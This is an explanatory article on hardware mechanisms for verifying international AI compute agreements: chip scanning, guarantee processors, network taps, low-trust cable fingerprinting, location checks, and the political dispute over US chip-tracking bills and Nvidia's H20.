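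Even a well-designed feature could contain a Trojan. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip companies disclose their designs, and that states then strip and scan a random sample of chips or oversee their manufacture. They also mention the Pentagon's accreditation programme as a possible source of trusted-foundry hardware, but such hardware would reassure only the United States.

Scanning an AI chip would take a long time. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, covers about 800 square millimetres. At the speed Puschner's team achieved on its 28 nm chip, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a single layer, and the H100's features are much finer. Baker and colleagues propose working on many layers and samples at once, or scanning only the part that handles security. Either would save time, but the states would still need the chip's layout to compare with the images.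 Nvidia and TSMC guard such information closely. However, Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, so disclosing the layout may do less harm than it seems.

### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the AI chip largely unchanged and placing a second chip, the guarantee processor, between it and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, so it could sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

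A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be open source, and all the states concerned would monitor the supply chain for the processors and enclosures until they were satisfied. The states would therefore have to trust a fairly small chip of known design instead of an AI accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both hardware built in from the start and hardware added to existing equipment.

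The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a limit. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They suggest that the processor might block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. As with a shared locking key, any state that could withhold the update could switch off its rival's data centres. Requiring a quorum lowers the risk from a single state, but an agreement between only two rivals has no neutral majority. A processor that only reported would avoid the risk of a shutdown and probably be easier to accept.

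The enclosure may be the weakest part, because the host could spend years attacking copies of it in private. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Simple devices on older nodes

Another option is to monitor the AI chips from outside. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on features of the AI chip, two use separate devices, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The separate devices are network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. Trusted computers would then compare these records with the host's account of what the chips did.

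A tap or sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the states have more ways to agree on one. Baker and colleagues suggest a single open design, as simple as possible, which the states might develop together. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and oversee their manufacture and assembly. It would also physically limit what the devices could transmit. The inspector could buy from suppliers it trusted and check the seals on a random sample of installed devices.

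Harack and colleagues add that such devices do not need a leading-edge process, so rivals could make them together in an older factory. They think inspectors can reliably image simple chips made at much larger nodes. Puschner's team missed altered cells only at 28 nm, so "older" should probably mean 40 nm or more. At the speed the team achieved on the 65 nm chip, photographing the lowest layer of a 10-square-millimetre chip would take about five days. Inspectors could still miss a change to the dopants.

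Watching chips from outside is less accurate, however. A power meter gives only a rough estimate of how much computation a chip has done, and a tap on the link between two server racks misses what happens inside each rack. To see all the traffic between AI chips, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware that manufacturers sometimes package with the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think separate devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That tolerance may shrink as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

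### Each side brings its own chips

The newest designs try to avoid processors that both sides must trust. Harack and colleagues had earlier asked whether two or three systems from different sources could check one another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this idea for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

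A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, extends the idea to a whole inspection system:

1. The inspector's tap reads the traffic on a cable in the host's data centre and sends out only hashes of it.
2. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, gives the host a copy of the tap's output. The host recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
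3. The host's equipment converts the tap's light signal to electricity and back. This removes any message hidden in the timing or the form of the light. A second splitter lets the inspector's device confirm that the host passed on the right hashes.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host must supply the original data to an isolated room in its own facility, where computers belonging to each side repeat the computation.
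5. A result leaves the room only if the two sides' computers agree on it.

Both states have to inspect the splitters and other optical parts, but these contain no logic. The inspector's tap can be a Chinese chip in an American data centre, or the reverse, because the host controls and checks everything that leaves the tap, and the host's data never leaves the building.

Random checks are practical here because they destroy nothing. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

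Repeating a large AI computation takes fast chips, which neither side can examine fully. Cankaya proposes that each side use a small, simple processor to direct a faster one, similar to Zebra's pairing of a slow trusted chip with a fast untrusted one. Proofs like Zebra's might eventually replace the room, but Harack and colleagues think they require far too much computation for now.

The design leaves several gaps. A tap on the outside cables is meant to stop the results of secret computing from leaving undetected, but it does not reveal the computing directly. Guards must also prevent anyone from carrying the results out or adding a hidden transmitter. The tap does nothing about a data centre that the host has not declared. A malicious device can also leak one bit each time it deliberately disagrees, so the two states would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate. They also need a way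 to decide whether a hash failed to match because someone cheated or because a machine malfunctioned.

### Cost, time and what exists

| Task | Estimate or target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 4 million H100s that have insecure features | $120 billion, at $30,000 each | Baker and colleagues |
| Add a new mechanism to AI chips and get enough of them into use | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
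| Design, build and install separate devices | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Make rules on data-centre computing verifiable at scale | A few years of intense work | Harack and colleagues |
| Build a demonstration of the cable device | A small team of engineers for a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Equip existing data centres with a full system | Target: weeks or months, and under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Cankaya |

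For the 4 million H100s, Cankaya's targets would mean spending less than $12 billion, and ideally less than $1.2 billion. These are goals for a system that nobody has built. The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a full rollout, because Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring may need a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Some of the parts exist. Confidential computing is on sale, fibre splitters are ordinary telecommunications parts, and developers have published a limited version of software that lets a chip certify how it produced a result. But according to Baker and colleagues, many other technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested, including suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*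 (2026) likewise lists guarantee processors, on-chip meters of computation and proofs of training as mechanisms that still need research. The mechanisms that are close to ready mostly serve monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those a treaty would need most are still in development.

### Location checks and the H20 dispute

The United States has been pursuing a mechanism that would serve only its own government. In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced versions of the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. As drafted, the checks could rely on inspections of facilities, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

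*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes how to check a chip's location by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The method is inexpensive and uses features that some chips already have, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also requires the chip's private key to stay in the chip, since anyone who copied the key could reply from somewhere else.

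On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and told the company to explain the risk and provide documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence for the allegation. But Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because a buyer has no practical way to confirm that a finished chip of this complexity contains nothing extra.

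Chinese observers linked the American bills to a wider system of control. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai lists the detailed checks that US rules require on customers' owners, finances and business history. It warns that Washington may also want to monitor how buyers use each chip throughout its working life.

Beijing then discouraged purchases. According to the newsletter AI Central, Beijing told Chinese firms to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, while US export conditions required the H200, a more powerful chip, to stay in China. The US commerce secretary confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, planned to double its 7 nm capacity that year. China's wish to build up its own chip industry could explain much of this even if Beijing did not fear backdoors, so the H20 affair is only moderate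 evidence of what Beijing would refuse on security grounds.

In the United States, the industry and its critics still disagree about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. By then senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence authorisation act.

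At the end of November Nvidia announced its own location check. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify on export controls to a Senate committee days later.

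These checks could help an AI agreement by making it harder to hide a large stock of chips. But an American company runs Fleet Intelligence for an American agency, and it gives China no way to check American data centres. It may also make Chinese officials more suspicious of any other mechanism in an American chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, warns that embedded US controls could lead even buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for other suppliers.

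### Would either side accept it?

Some designers of these systems are sceptical about jointly trusted chips. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals could both trust. The working paper cites three decades of arms-control research that produced no suitable chips except extremely simple ones, and Trojans made by changing only the dopants. It treats any chip made outside the relying state as untrusted, even after inspection.

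Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about making simple chips together. For a small device on an old node, open designs, joint supervision and random scans could leave few ways to cheat. But Cankaya's rule is safer, and following it should be relatively easy, because both the United States and China have foundries that can make such a device. The parts that handle fast optical signals are harder, because they need sophisticated processors of their own. Cankaya writes that making them secure enough for even one state's security agencies takes years.

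Political objections apply to every design. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist any joint supervision that exposes manufacturing secrets. They also mention earlier arguments that verifying AI is politically infeasible because a check thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much. They reply that these arguments overlooked methods that keep the underlying data private, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes a similar case. This is a good answer to worries about models and data, but it does not settle whether a government would let a rival's guards and equipment into its data centres, especially those that do military work. Recent technical surveys do not settle this either, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explicitly excludes sovereignty concerns from its assessment.

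Supporters also argue that the equipment need not be perfect. A state that cheats but wants to stay in the agreement must never be caught, and it cannot be sure which records the inspector will choose. Defeating several layers at once would also require more people, any of whom might talk. This helps against repeated, large-scale cheating, but it is less reassuring if one secret training run could give a state a decisive advantage, because the state might then accept a high risk of discovery.

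States could also fall back on switching off chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires AI hardware to stay off if the treaty's technical body decides that existing methods cannot show what the chips are doing. Inspectors or other approved methods must keep confirming that the hardware is off. Checking that a machine has no power is far easier than checking what it is computing. But the state with more AI chips would give up more computing power, so it would have a strong reason to want working verification hardware.

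Baker and colleagues think governments' attitudes could change quickly after a disaster or a near miss, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. Equipment that takes years to develop would then arrive late unless work on it had already begun. The separate devices could be ready sooner, and a state can build and test its own version without its rival's consent.
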